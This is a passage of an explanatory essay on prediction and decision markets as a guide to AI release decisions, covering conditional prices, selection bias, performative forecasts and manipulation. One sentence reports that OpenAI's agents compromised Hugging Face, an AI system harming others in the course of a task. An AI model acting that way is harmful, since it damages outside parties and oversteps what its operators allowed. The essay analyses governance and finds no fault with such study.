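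Robin Hanson has argued that markets are also disruptive because they take away people's excuses. A manager whose project is late can't claim that nobody expected it if colleagues' bets had put the chance of finishing on time at 20% for three months. Betting can also damage morale, since an employee who has bet against a colleague's project gains when it fails.

According to Yagudin and colleagues, Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with university researchers ended, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates left. If senior managers had relied on the prices, they would probably have found someone else to run the markets.

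### What is known about Anthropic's market

Google and Anthropic have both built internal markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project, according to *Prediction markets*, a late 2025 newsletter article by Kubinec. Kubinec mentions this in a single sentence and credits The Information.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the number of traders, the accuracy of the prices or a list of the questions. There is no public sign that anyone consulted the market before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 or delayed pretraining in November. The one known question is about when a team will finish, and Google's traders were most overconfident on that kind of question.

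### From deadlines to dangerous models

Some of the questions that matter before a release resemble those that companies have already tested. The table gives three examples.

| Question for employees | Time until the answer | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will the safety tests finish before the planned launch? | Weeks | Google's deadline questions, which overpriced success by about 24 points |
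| Will the new classifier block 99% of attacks in the next test? | Weeks | Google's product-quality questions, with no significant optimism |
| Will criminals use the model in a $100 million attack within 90 days of release? | About 15 months | None |

Answers to the first two would help a release committee. Suppose a launch depends on fixing a flaw by Friday, and traders put the team's chance at 46%. Google's early record suggests the real chance could be closer to 20%, so the committee could start planning for a delay. After a year or two of such questions, it would know how far to trust the traders' forecasts.

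The third question would produce no such record. Ford's traders saw their results every week and Google's every quarter, but the cyberattack contract drafted earlier could take about 15 months to settle.

A market on rare events can even reward people whose estimates are wrong. Suppose 90 employees think the chance of a serious attack after each release is 2%, ten safety testers think it is 20%, and everyone starts with the same number of points. If the price is the average estimate weighted by points, as in the model described at the start, the price is 3.8%. If the testers are right, there is still a 51% chance that three releases in a row will pass without an attack, and the testers would lose points each time. If traders keep their points from one release to the next, the testers' share would fall from 10% to 5.7%, and the price for the fourth release would drop to 3.0%. Giving everyone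 fresh points for each release, as Google did each quarter, would prevent this decline but leave the price at 3.8%. The testers might also stop trading after losing three times.

Google's correction depended on engineers who understood a project but had little to gain from it. An AI company may have fewer such people for its next flagship model, because many employees own shares and a successful launch could be worth far more to them than a $100 raffle prize. Google's employees often owned shares too, but one late chat feature would hardly have affected the share price. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to that price, so its record doesn't show what happens when the whole staff has a large stake in the outcome.

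Employees may also share beliefs that have nothing to do with money. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff may be better informed, and the question was about AI's capabilities rather than its dangers. But if employees agreed as strongly about safety, few would bet against the majority, and outsiders who disagreed couldn't enter the market.

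Such a bias wouldn't necessarily make an incident look too unlikely. An attack depends partly on criminals outside the company, and Google's traders were too pessimistic about outside events. Koch's traders, who bet only on outside events, showed almost no consistent bias. An attack also depends on whether the company's safeguards work, and employees betting on that would be judging their colleagues' work, much as Google's employees did when they bet on deadlines.

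Secrecy would limit the number of traders further. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a price implying that its next model will fail a safety test could be inside information, and a leak could also move public prediction markets. The company would probably have to restrict the market to people who already knew the test results. Koch's market had 57 traders who made only about nine trades per question, yet its prices were well calibrated, which suggests that a few dozen traders can be enough. But they were forecasting things like unemployment and oil prices, for which past figures and often other people's forecasts were public. In an AI company, the few dozen people with access would probably include many of those trying to get the model launched.

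## Reading a conditional price as advice

A decision market runs a separate conditional market for each option, so that a release committee can compare the risk of an attack with and without a launch.

### Two prices and a refund

Suppose one market prices the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack if a company releases Model M on 1 March, and another prices the chance of such an attack if the company holds M back until June. Both markets have to count attacks made with any AI model. If they counted only attacks made with M, the second price would be close to zero and would not reflect the risk that attackers use other models instead.

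If the company releases M, contracts in the first market settle as usual, and the exchange refunds all trades in the second. If it holds M back, the reverse happens. A possible refund shouldn't affect what a trader is willing to pay, so the price in the first market should reflect the chance of an attack in cases where the company releases M. If contracts trade at $0.06 in the first market and $0.02 in the second, the committee might conclude that releasing M raises the risk by four percentage points.

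An exchange can get the same number from ordinary contracts, as Robin Hanson showed in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides on whether moving American troops would make a war more likely. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the company releases M costs $0.80, and one that pays $1 if the company releases M and an attack follows costs $0.048. Dividing the second price by the first gives 6%.

Neither price includes the model's benefits. A company that always chose the option with the lower attack price would almost never release anything, so someone has to decide whether those benefits justify four extra percentage points of risk.

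### Hanson's proposal for government

Hanson would settle that kind of question by voting. *Futarchy* describes his system of the same name, in which citizens "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which could start from national income and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Traders then bet on what the measure will be if a proposed policy becomes law and if it doesn't. The policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected welfare.

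Hanson thinks governments often adopt harmful policies that well-informed people could have warned them about. He also thinks people can fairly easily tell afterwards whether a country is rich and satisfied or poor and miserable, which is enough to settle the bets. Betting then draws out expertise, because people who know little either stay away or lose their money. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), the academic version of the argument, works through 33 design issues.

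Open Philanthropy (2014) describes two of Hanson's examples of smaller uses for the idea. An aid organisation could fund the projects that traders expect to reduce deaths most, and markets could estimate a large company's share price if its chief executive left. For frontier AI, the vote on values would be harder to arrange than the betting. A company's shareholders would choose a measure close to profit, and the people most exposed to an attack have no vote.

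### How a correct price becomes bad advice

Suppose a laboratory's safety tests come back clean 70% of the time and bad the other 30%. A model with clean tests has a 2% chance of leading to a serious attack after release, and a model with bad tests has a 30% chance. Traders know these figures but not the latest model's test results.

If the laboratory releases a model only after clean tests, the contract on "attack if released" should trade at $0.02. Traders get their money back on models that don't pass, so the price reflects only the risk from models that do. The price is well calibrated, since 2% of the laboratory's releases lead to attacks.

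Suppose an executive sees the 2% price before the tests are finished and proposes to skip the remaining tests and launch. The chance of an attack would then be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30%, or 10.4%. The price was low because the tests were going to stop the dangerous launches, so it doesn't measure the risk of launching without them.

The price depends on how strictly traders expect the laboratory to follow its own rule.

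| How often the laboratory releases after bad tests | Price of "attack if released" |
|---|---:|
| Never | 2.0% |
| One time in ten | 3.2% |
| Half the time | 6.9% |
| Always | 10.4% |

Adding the second market can make the advice worse. A badly behaved model may cause harm even if the company never releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised Hugging Face. Suppose both markets count such accidents as well as attacks. Suppose also that if the company holds the model back, the chance of a serious incident is 1% after clean tests and 5% after bad ones.

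| | Risk if released | Risk if held back |
|---|---:|---:|
| After clean tests | 2% | 1% |
| After bad tests | 30% | 5% |
| Average over all models | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Market price, if the laboratory follows its tests | 2% | 5% |

Releasing the model is more dangerous than pausing it, whatever the tests find. Yet the market prices make release appear to cut the risk from 5% to 2%, because the 2% is for models that passed the tests and the 5% is for models that failed.

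The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this to a common mistake in medical statistics. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner, richer and more active. Randomised trials suggest taking the vitamin helps only a little, if at all. A conditional market likewise estimates the chance of an attack in worlds where the company releases the model, and those worlds may differ from others in many ways besides the release.

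The error can also make a release look too dangerous. If a cautious company would release its model only after a rival released a similar one, the price of "attack if released" would include the danger from the rival's model.

### What Hanson and his critics disagree about

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his 2025 reply to Dynomight, he says he discussed it in a 1999 talk. The bias arises when someone learns something after traders have set a price, and that information affects the decision. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with first stating the problem in full generality.

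The bias can remain even if the price alone makes the decision, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher price when the market closes gets flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes, because if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

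Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, traders bid B far above A, although they knew A was more likely to land heads. The final prices were right because everyone knew by then what B was.

In a harder version, the market is as likely to close on any given day as the truth about B is to come out. Half the time the market closes first, and a B contract has a 59% chance of paying. The other half, the truth comes out first, and holders win if B is the heads coin and get a refund if it isn't. A fair price for B is then 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about $0.74, so the market picks the worse coin whenever it closes before the truth is known. B would still be priced above A if it had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin. If the choice were between two AI models, traders would tend to make the less understood one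 look safer than it is, because a bad discovery would cancel their bets on it.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts solves the problem as long as the exchange refunds everyone whenever the final price falls below a cutoff. Two traders who disagree only about what would have happened in the refunded cases expect the same winnings, so they have no reason to bid differently.

A commenter on the essay argued that the distortion matters less for the option about to be chosen. In a market on cancer treatments, traders might overpay for "cut off the left leg", expecting a refund unless a scan shows that amputation would work. If the price rose enough that amputation was about to go ahead without a scan, anyone who thought it useless would sell. The market could therefore rank the best option first even if its other prices were wrong. This defence works when traders can see the decision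 coming, which they can't do in the harder coin market.

Hanson accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. But he thinks organisations can avoid the bias in practice by letting people with inside information trade, and by announcing the time of a decision shortly before making it, so that traders need not worry about what the decision-maker will learn later. When the right time to decide is uncertain, he proposes opening a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. Making some decisions at random also works, because a random choice reveals nothing about what the decision-maker knows.

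A conditional price is sound advice if the committee knows nothing relevant that the traders don't, or if the price is the one at the moment of decision and includes everything the committee knows. In the earlier example, a laboratory could publish its test results on Monday, let people trade until Friday, and decide then without looking at new evidence. The price would move to 2% or 30%, and either figure would be right for that model.

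AI companies would find this harder than Hanson's account suggests. They can't publish a working jailbreak, and letting staff trade on it could reveal its existence to criminals. In June 2026, the government acted on evidence that Anthropic had received only verbally. Traders betting on whether an attack would happen if the government ordered a shutdown would mostly have been guessing what officials knew. A weekly market with a "wait" option would also spread a small group of traders over many more contracts.

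### Why an honest expert may earn nothing

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described a different problem in 2010, which arises even if nobody learns anything new. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, illustrates it with a manager choosing between two software developers. The same problem could arise when an AI company chooses between two safeguards.

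Suppose a company will launch its model with one of two classifiers, A or B, and has promised to use the one with the lower attack price. The price is 8% for A and 4% for B. An analyst knows that B's price is right but A's should be 5%. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with *b* set at $100,000, lowering A's price to 5% has an expected profit of about $698 if the company uses A. But B's price is still lower, so the company uses B, the exchange cancels the trade on A, and the analyst earns nothing.

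The analyst could also raise B's price to 6%. The company would then choose A, the worse classifier, the exchange would cancel the false trade on B, and the analyst could expect to make the $698. The analyst would do this only for the money, without caring which classifier the company used.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can rule this out in a market that always picks the option that looks best. They also showed that a decision-maker can pay a single expert to name the best option honestly, which may be a reason to hire one good adviser instead of opening a market.

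### Paying more for unlikely choices

Chen and colleagues found a way to reward traders for honest forecasts. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, picks one at random according to those chances, and divides the payouts by the probability of the option picked.

Suppose the company uses the classifier with the lower price 90% of the time and the other classifier 10% of the time. The analyst honestly lowers A's price from 8% to 5% and leaves B alone. B's price is still lower, so A has a 10% chance of being used, and its payouts are ten times larger than usual. If the company uses A and no attack follows, the analyst receives about $32,100 instead of $3,210. If an attack does follow, the analyst pays about $470,000 instead of $47,000. At a 5% risk of attack, the analyst's expected profit is about $6,980 when the company uses A. Since that happens one time in ten,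 the overall expected profit is back to $698.

The analyst no longer gains by lying. If the analyst also raised B's price to 6%, A would become the likely choice, but its payouts would shrink enough to keep the expected profit on A at $698. The company might now use B, so the false trade would lose the analyst about $399 on average instead of nothing.

The drawback is that the stakes can become very large. Our analyst must be able to cover a loss of $470,000 for an expected profit of $698, and the sponsor's payments grow by the same factor. If traders had correctly raised A's price from 8% to 50% before an attack, the sponsor would owe them about $183,000 under the ordinary rule, $1.8 million if A had a 10% chance of being chosen, and $18 million if it had a 1% chance. Chen and colleagues proved that the possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The company cannot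 set the probability at zero either, because experts would then earn the same whatever they said about that option.

Wang's *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (2020) proposes insurance that would pass the sponsor's risk to a third party. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that experts forecast a substitute measure, so that the decision-maker doesn't have to choose at random. For two classifiers, the substitute could be a laboratory test that the company promises to run on both.

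All this assumes that experts care only about their winnings in the market, so it would not stop a manipulator.

### What a developer could leave to chance

Chen and colleagues proposed this remedy but doubted that managers would follow it, calling the idea "simply not credible behavior". A manager who has promised to hire the slower developer one time in ten will want to break the promise when the draw selects that developer.

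A laboratory would be right to break such a promise if the draw selected a dangerous model for release. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example released 5% of its badly tested models at random. These would make up 1.5% of all its models, and each release would carry a 30% chance of a serious attack. No board could later defend taking that risk to improve a forecast. If traders expected the board to overrule the draw, they would ignore it, and the price would return to 2%.

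A random choice is much easier to defend when every option is acceptable. After a model has passed its tests, a company could draw lots between launching on 1 March and launching on 12 April. Two conditional markets could then estimate whether giving software makers six more weeks to fix flaws in their products would reduce the risk. Because the draw comes after the tests, both prices would apply to models that had passed, which is the information the committee needs at that point. The company could lose up to six weeks of sales.

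Staggered access gives a company another chance to randomise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations first. A company with 200 suitable applicants could choose at random which hundred got its model a month early. Traders could forecast how many serious flaws each group would fix, or how often its accounts would try to misuse the model. This wouldn't work for a $100 million attack, because an attacker in one group could hit a victim in the other. A month with a few hundred customers would also reveal little about such a rare event.

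A company could also randomly assign each user account one of two classifiers and have traders forecast how many jailbreaks each classifier would stop. With thousands of attempts a week, though, the company would soon be able to measure this without a market.

A developer can therefore get reliable prices for choices it would be willing to make at random, such as the launch date or the order of access, but not for the release of a model that failed its tests, where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

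### Grants chosen by a market

Cryptocurrency organisations have run most of the real trials. In 2025 the blockchain network Optimism let a play-money market and its usual Grants Council each pick five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would get 100,000 of the network's tokens. Forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received the grant. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

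Two projects appeared on both lists. Deposits in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's top five. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The market's list included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer on either list. A member of the council objected in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when measured in the cryptocurrency ether, so its gain in dollars came from rising prices.

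The forecasts were far too high. Traders expected the five winners to gain a total of about $239 million, but they gained about $31 million. The top-ranked project, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million but stayed at zero. Optimism suggested that inflated forecasts cost traders nothing because they were using play money, and that people may have traded to win grants for projects they favoured. One participant, who had started with only 100 points, wrote in *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions* about hesitating to sell because the sale would have changed the top five.

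Another problem with the trial was that traders forecast each project's growth with a grant but not without one, so a project that was going to grow anyway would look like an excellent choice. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tried to isolate the effect of the money by comparing projects just above and just below the cutoff, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts. After accounting for each project's earlier growth, it found no statistically significant effect from the grants, though with only five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones it could have missed a real effect. A release committee would make the same mistake by looking only at the chance of an attack if the model is released, without comparing it to the chance if the model is paused.

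The Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols* announced a successor in which forecasters could lose what they staked, starting with a market in July 2025 to award a $100,000 grant. Conditional markets have also reached AI safety, though not release decisions. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a start-up's plan to use them to choose research projects for a mentoring programme.

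### MetaDAO's token

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, goes further and lets markets decide its proposals. People trade MetaDAO's token in two markets, one that counts if a proposal passes and one that counts if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price in the first market is far enough above the average in the second. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* mentions a gap of 3% and adds that the method seems useful only for decisions big enough to move the token's price.

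MetaDAO's traders have rejected some bad deals, including a plan to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at 30% to 40% below the market price, as The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports. In an earlier case, a trader named Ben Hawkins wanted to buy $50,000 of tokens at a discount. One of MetaDAO's founders told Solana Compass, in *The Rise of MetaDAO*, that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to make the proposal look good, and that other traders pushed back until it failed. This is weaker evidence that the market resists manipulation than it sounds, because a failed proposal cancels the trades in its "pass" market, so Hawkins probably got much of that money back. Other traders could also easily see that selling tokens below their market price would hurt existing holders.

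Blockworks reports that any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel a proposal, so market prices alone don't determine the outcome either. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that such reviewers are unavoidable, because proposal writers can raise the "pass" price without making the token more valuable.

MetaDAO avoids the long wait for an outcome by using the price of its own token as its measure of success. An AI company with public shares could likewise compare its expected share price with and without a launch. But if someone used the model in a cyberattack on a hospital, the share price would fall only as far as investors expected the attack to reduce the company's profits, through damages, lost customers or new regulation.

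### The price of an option nobody expects

In the summer of 2024, Manifold ran a popular play-money market on whether Kamala Harris would win the presidency, with a separate price for each possible running mate. Commentators quoted it as evidence about whom Harris should choose. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* explains why many of the prices meant very little. Manifold kept its trading fees even when it cancelled a market, so anyone who corrected the price of a candidate Harris was not going to pick was sure to lose a little money.

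The essay's author noticed that somebody had pushed Harris's chance of winning with Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, as her running mate down to 38%. The author thought this implausible and bought it back up to 44%, Harris's overall chance at the time. The trade took 140 points, worth 20 cents at most, and would cost less than half a cent after the refund. Manifold's politics newsletter then gave Whitmer four paragraphs, citing the market as evidence that she was a serious candidate.

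The price of "attack if held back" could be easy to manipulate when traders expect a launch. Suppose they think there is a 95% chance that the company will release its model. Someone who would make $1,000 by correcting a mistake in the price can expect only $50, because the exchange cancels the trade if the model is released. Few people would do the research for $50, so an executive could cheaply raise the price and argue that delay was just as dangerous as release.

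## Prices and bets that change the outcome

The price of a contract on an AI attack could change the chance of the attack. A high price could persuade a company to pause, which would make the attack less likely and the forecast wrong. It could also draw criminals to a model that traders consider vulnerable, which would make the attack more likely, and the forecast may then come true. A trader who owns the contract could also cause the attack and collect the payout.

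### A warning that prevents the attack

Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a serious attack is 30% if a company releases its model and 2% if it pauses. A contract pays $1 if an attack happens, with no refunds, and the company has promised to pause if the contract's price rises above $0.20. At any price up to $0.20, the company will release the model, so the contract is worth $0.30 and traders buy. Above $0.20, the company will pause, so the contract is worth $0.02 and traders sell. No price matches what the contract is worth, even though the traders know both risks exactly.

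A committee might react more gradually. Suppose the chance of a pause is zero at a price of 10% and rises evenly to 100% at a price of 30%. At a price *p* between those two, the chance of a pause is (*p* − 0.10)/0.20, and the chance of an attack is:

0.30 − 0.28 × (*p* − 0.10)/0.20

A correct price has to equal this chance, and only a price of about 18.3% does. At that price, the chance of a pause is 41.7%.

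*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after people have reacted to it. At least one fixed point exists if the chance of the event doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. The promise to pause above $0.20 creates such a jump, which is why no price is a fixed point.

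Traders might still have trouble settling on a price of 18.3%. If the price is 15%, the chance of an attack is 23%, so they might push the price up to 23%. That makes a pause more likely, and the chance of an attack falls to about 12%. If traders then lower the price to 12%, the chance rises to about 27%, and the swings grow until the price alternates between 2% and 30%. Traders could avoid this by anticipating the committee's reaction instead of responding to the latest price. The swings would also die out if the chance of a pause rose more gradually, over a range of prices wider than 28 percentage points.

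### What a committee can learn from such a price

The 18.3% price is well calibrated, but the committee needs to compare the 30% risk if it releases the model with the 2% risk if it pauses. The price is an average of those two risks, weighted by how likely traders think each decision is. The table shows how the price would change if the model were more or less dangerous, with the risk during a pause held at 2%.

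| Risk if the company releases the model | Consistent price | Chance of a pause |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 15% | 13.0% | 15% |
| 30% | 18.3% | 42% |
| 60% | 22.8% | 64% |
| 90% | 24.8% | 74% |

Raising the risk from 30% to 90% raises the price by only 6.5 points, and the company would still release the more dangerous model about a quarter of the time. If the committee knew exactly how it reacted to prices, it could work backwards from the price to the risk. But at a price of 22.8%, a one-point error would change the risk estimate from 60% to 73%, and errors in thin markets are often larger.

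*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses the same difficulty for company boards and bank regulators. A middling share price might mean that the chief executive is mediocre but not bad enough to replace, or that the chief executive is terrible and investors expect the board to step in.

Something similar could happen with AI models. Suppose a committee reliably pauses any model whose release risk is above 20%. Contracts on a harmless model with a 2% release risk and a dangerous one with a 30% release risk would then both trade at $0.02, because traders would expect the committee to pause the dangerous model. The committee couldn't tell the two models apart by price and would have to rely on its own tests.

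In Bond and colleagues' model, traders know a firm's condition exactly, while the regulator's own estimate can be wrong by up to *κ* in either direction. Let *T* be the amount that intervention adds to the firm's expected cash flow at the point where the regulator is undecided. If *κ* is less than *T*/2, the regulator can combine the price with its own estimate and always make the decision it wants. But if *κ* is only slightly below *T*/2, a regulator who watches share prices may instead intervene too often. If *κ* is greater than *T*/2, the regulator can't reliably make the right decision, and if its information is poor enough, no consistent price exists. Bond and colleagues interpret this last case as a market where dealers stop offering to trade.

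These problems arise even though the traders in the model know everything about the firm. An AI company that cut back its own testing because it had a market would therefore also make the market less useful.

The same paper considers several remedies. Publishing the regulator's own estimate prevents the excessive interventions, but it doesn't help a regulator whose information is poor. A binding promise to follow the price doesn't solve the problem either, though it can at least keep trading from breaking down. Under such a promise, the regulator's action depends only on the price, so every level of risk needs a different price, and the regulator has to make some wrong decisions to keep the prices different. The gradual rule in the table has this defect.

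A second contract, which pays $1 if the regulator intervenes, works however little the regulator knows. In the AI example, a contract on a pause would cost $0.417. The committee could take the attack price, subtract the part that comes from attacks during a pause, and divide the rest by the chance of a release:

(0.183 − 0.417 × 0.02)/0.583 = 0.30

This recovers the release risk, but only if the committee has a good estimate of the 2% and the selection problem in conditional markets doesn't bias the result. The exchange must also be able to verify a pause, which would have been hard with Anthropic's pretraining delay before Amodei disclosed it. Company insiders could also exploit a contract on a pause much more easily than one on an attack.

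Traders may also have less reason to share what they know. In *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) modeled how a government that learns from prices can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on their information. Suppose an analyst discovers the 30% risk and buys 10,000 attack contracts at an average of $0.10. If the company ignores the price and releases the model, the analyst expects to receive $3,000 on a $1,000 purchase. If the purchase leads to a pause, the expected payout is $200. The analyst would do better to buy quietly and stay silent until the release.

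A conditional market on "attack if released" removes this penalty by refunding the analyst's $1,000 if the model is paused. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies the same idea to individual experts, who give a separate forecast for each possible action and are paid according to the action taken and the outcome.

### Forecasters who profit from their own influence

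A company could hire one expert instead of running a market, but an expert who influences the decision can have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the company applies the gradual rule to the expert's forecast and pays the expert by Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 18.3% is accurate and has an expected score of 0.150. A forecast of 30% makes the company certain to pause, which lowers the chance of an attack to 2% and gives an expected score of 0.098. The second forecast is 28 points too high but earns the expert more, because the pause makes an attack rare and therefore easier to forecast.

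Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that remains accurate after it influences the outcome). In their simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. For a yes/no event, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as desired, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the forecast. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee such small errors.

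Markets reduce this problem by dividing the influence among many people. The researchers model the market price as a wealth-weighted average of traders' forecasts. Small traders can barely affect the decision, so they do best by forecasting accurately. If every trader is small, the price is close to a fixed point.

That changes if one trader is large. Suppose one trader in the AI example has 30% of the money and the rest belongs to very small traders, all with Brier-style payoffs. The large trader would forecast about 26%, and the price would be 19.6% even though the true chance of an attack was 16.6%. This trader wants only a good score and doesn't care whether the company releases the model. A rival who wanted a pause might push the price even higher.

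### When a forecast makes itself true

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper gives a probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes:

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once depositors had reacted to it, but 60% is a tipping point. If the newspaper prints 65%, the chance becomes 66%, and repeatedly revising the forecast to match leads up to 90%. If it prints 55%, the chance becomes 54%, and the revisions lead down to 10%. Someone who pushed a market price from 10% to 65% could start the same climb, and the final price of 90% would be accurate.

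The numbers in this example are invented, but the mechanism is familiar. Depositors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to withdraw first. An AI company could similarly lose customers if a high market price convinced them that the government was about to suspend the company's model. With fewer customers, the company would have less reason to fight the suspension. It is less obvious how a loss of customers would make a cyberattack more likely.

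Criminals could make the price of an attack contract self-fulfilling more directly. Suppose the chance of an attack would be 3% if nobody could see a price, and each percentage point in the price attracts enough extra attempts to raise that chance by half a point. The price would then match the actual chance of an attack at 6%. Half of that risk would come from publishing the price, yet after many releases the market would look perfectly calibrated. High prices might also prompt software makers to fix flaws sooner, so the overall effect could go either way.

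Rivals could create another feedback loop. If traders thought there was an 80% chance that a company would launch a powerful model by June, a competitor might shorten its own safety tests to launch first. The company might then bring its launch forward too. The launch contract would pay out, and both models would have had less testing.

The best evidence that published forecasts change behaviour comes from elections. Before France reformed its voting rules, people in some overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the result. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, estimated that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made people more likely to vote for the expected winner. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* found that turnout fell by three to four points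 after Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while French polling stations were still open.

Voters have more reason to react to exit polls than to forecasts, because exit polls report votes already cast. But in experiments, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021, *Projecting Confidence*) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning also made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. Lower turnout doesn't necessarily make a forecast come true, since the favourite's supporters may be the ones who stay at home.

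None of these studies involved a prediction market price or companies racing to release a product. *Price as Focal Point* argues that prices influence donors, politicians and journalists more than ordinary voters, and that a price change has to last to affect what people do. After the first presidential debate of 2024, Donald Trump's price on Polymarket rose by 11 points, but four hours later only two of those points remained. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, the price again rose by 11 points, and the rise lasted. The paper predicts that the lasting rise had more influence, but it doesn't measure what donors or politicians did in response.

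Many people now see these prices in the news without visiting an exchange. Ibrahim and Zaki list Polymarket's agreement with Dow Jones, which covers the *Wall Street Journal*, and similar deals between exchanges and CNN, CNBC and Fox. They point out that an article stays online after the odds it quotes have changed.

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) suggests that a high price doesn't reliably help people reach their own goals. It studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The study can't rule out that high prices encouraged people somewhat, because nobody knows how they would have done without a market. The people's own trades accounted for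 38% of the late price movement towards the actual outcome. Staff at an AI company might likewise be the best source of price corrections in a market on the company's launch date, if the rules let them trade.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003, fear that traders would profit from violence led the US government to cancel its Policy Analysis Market project within a day. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, had paid for the market's development. Hanson, who helped design it, describes the plan in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would forecast political instability, military activity and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries, along with American military casualties and Western deaths and injuries from terrorism. They could also bet on combinations, such as how Saudi Arabia's stability would change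 if American troops left.

On 28 July, four days before the first traders could register, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference. Wyden and Dorgan (2003) accused the government of encouraging people to "make money from atrocities and terrorist attacks". The next day, the Senate's Democratic leader complained that even terrorists could place bets and that the programme might give them an incentive to attack (Daschle (2003), in *Trading in Death*). The Pentagon cancelled the project that morning.

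Hanson replied that the senators were wrong, because the market would not have offered bets on individual attacks. He added that nobody in Congress had asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the offending parts. But the critics had reason to think that people might bet on particular acts of violence. The project's website had a sample screen that included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. In May, DARPA had also used the example of a biological attack on Israel when it described the wider programme to Congress.

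Critics exaggerated the money involved. Daschle put the cost at $8 million, but Hanson says the programme's manager had requested that sum for future years and never received it. The team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it planned to limit each bet to a few tens of dollars. A $50 bet at a price of $0.04 would have paid $1,250, a small incentive to carry out a terrorist attack.

DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) gave different reasons for the cancellation. The agency's director asked whether adversaries could manipulate the market, and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. The second question also applies to the analyst who loses money when a warning leads to a pause.

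Hanson later defended markets on terrorism itself. According to Peter (2005), in *Terrorism Futures*, Hanson argued that they might reveal useful information about terrorists' methods and targets. Peter found this somewhat plausible but thought it would be far more valuable to forecast how changes in security budgets affect the harm from terrorism. For AI, the equivalent would be a contract on how much a new safeguard reduces total losses from cybercrime, which no single attacker could easily control.

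### Could a bet pay for an attack?

The economist Kip Viscusi objected to a terrorism market because people "may have an incentive to launch a terrorist attack" to collect on a bet. *Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism* replies that terrorists could profit more easily in ordinary financial markets, and that the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone had done so. A reader of Econlib's *Viscusi on Risk* (2007), which carried the same argument, added that terrorists might avoid betting because it could alert the authorities.

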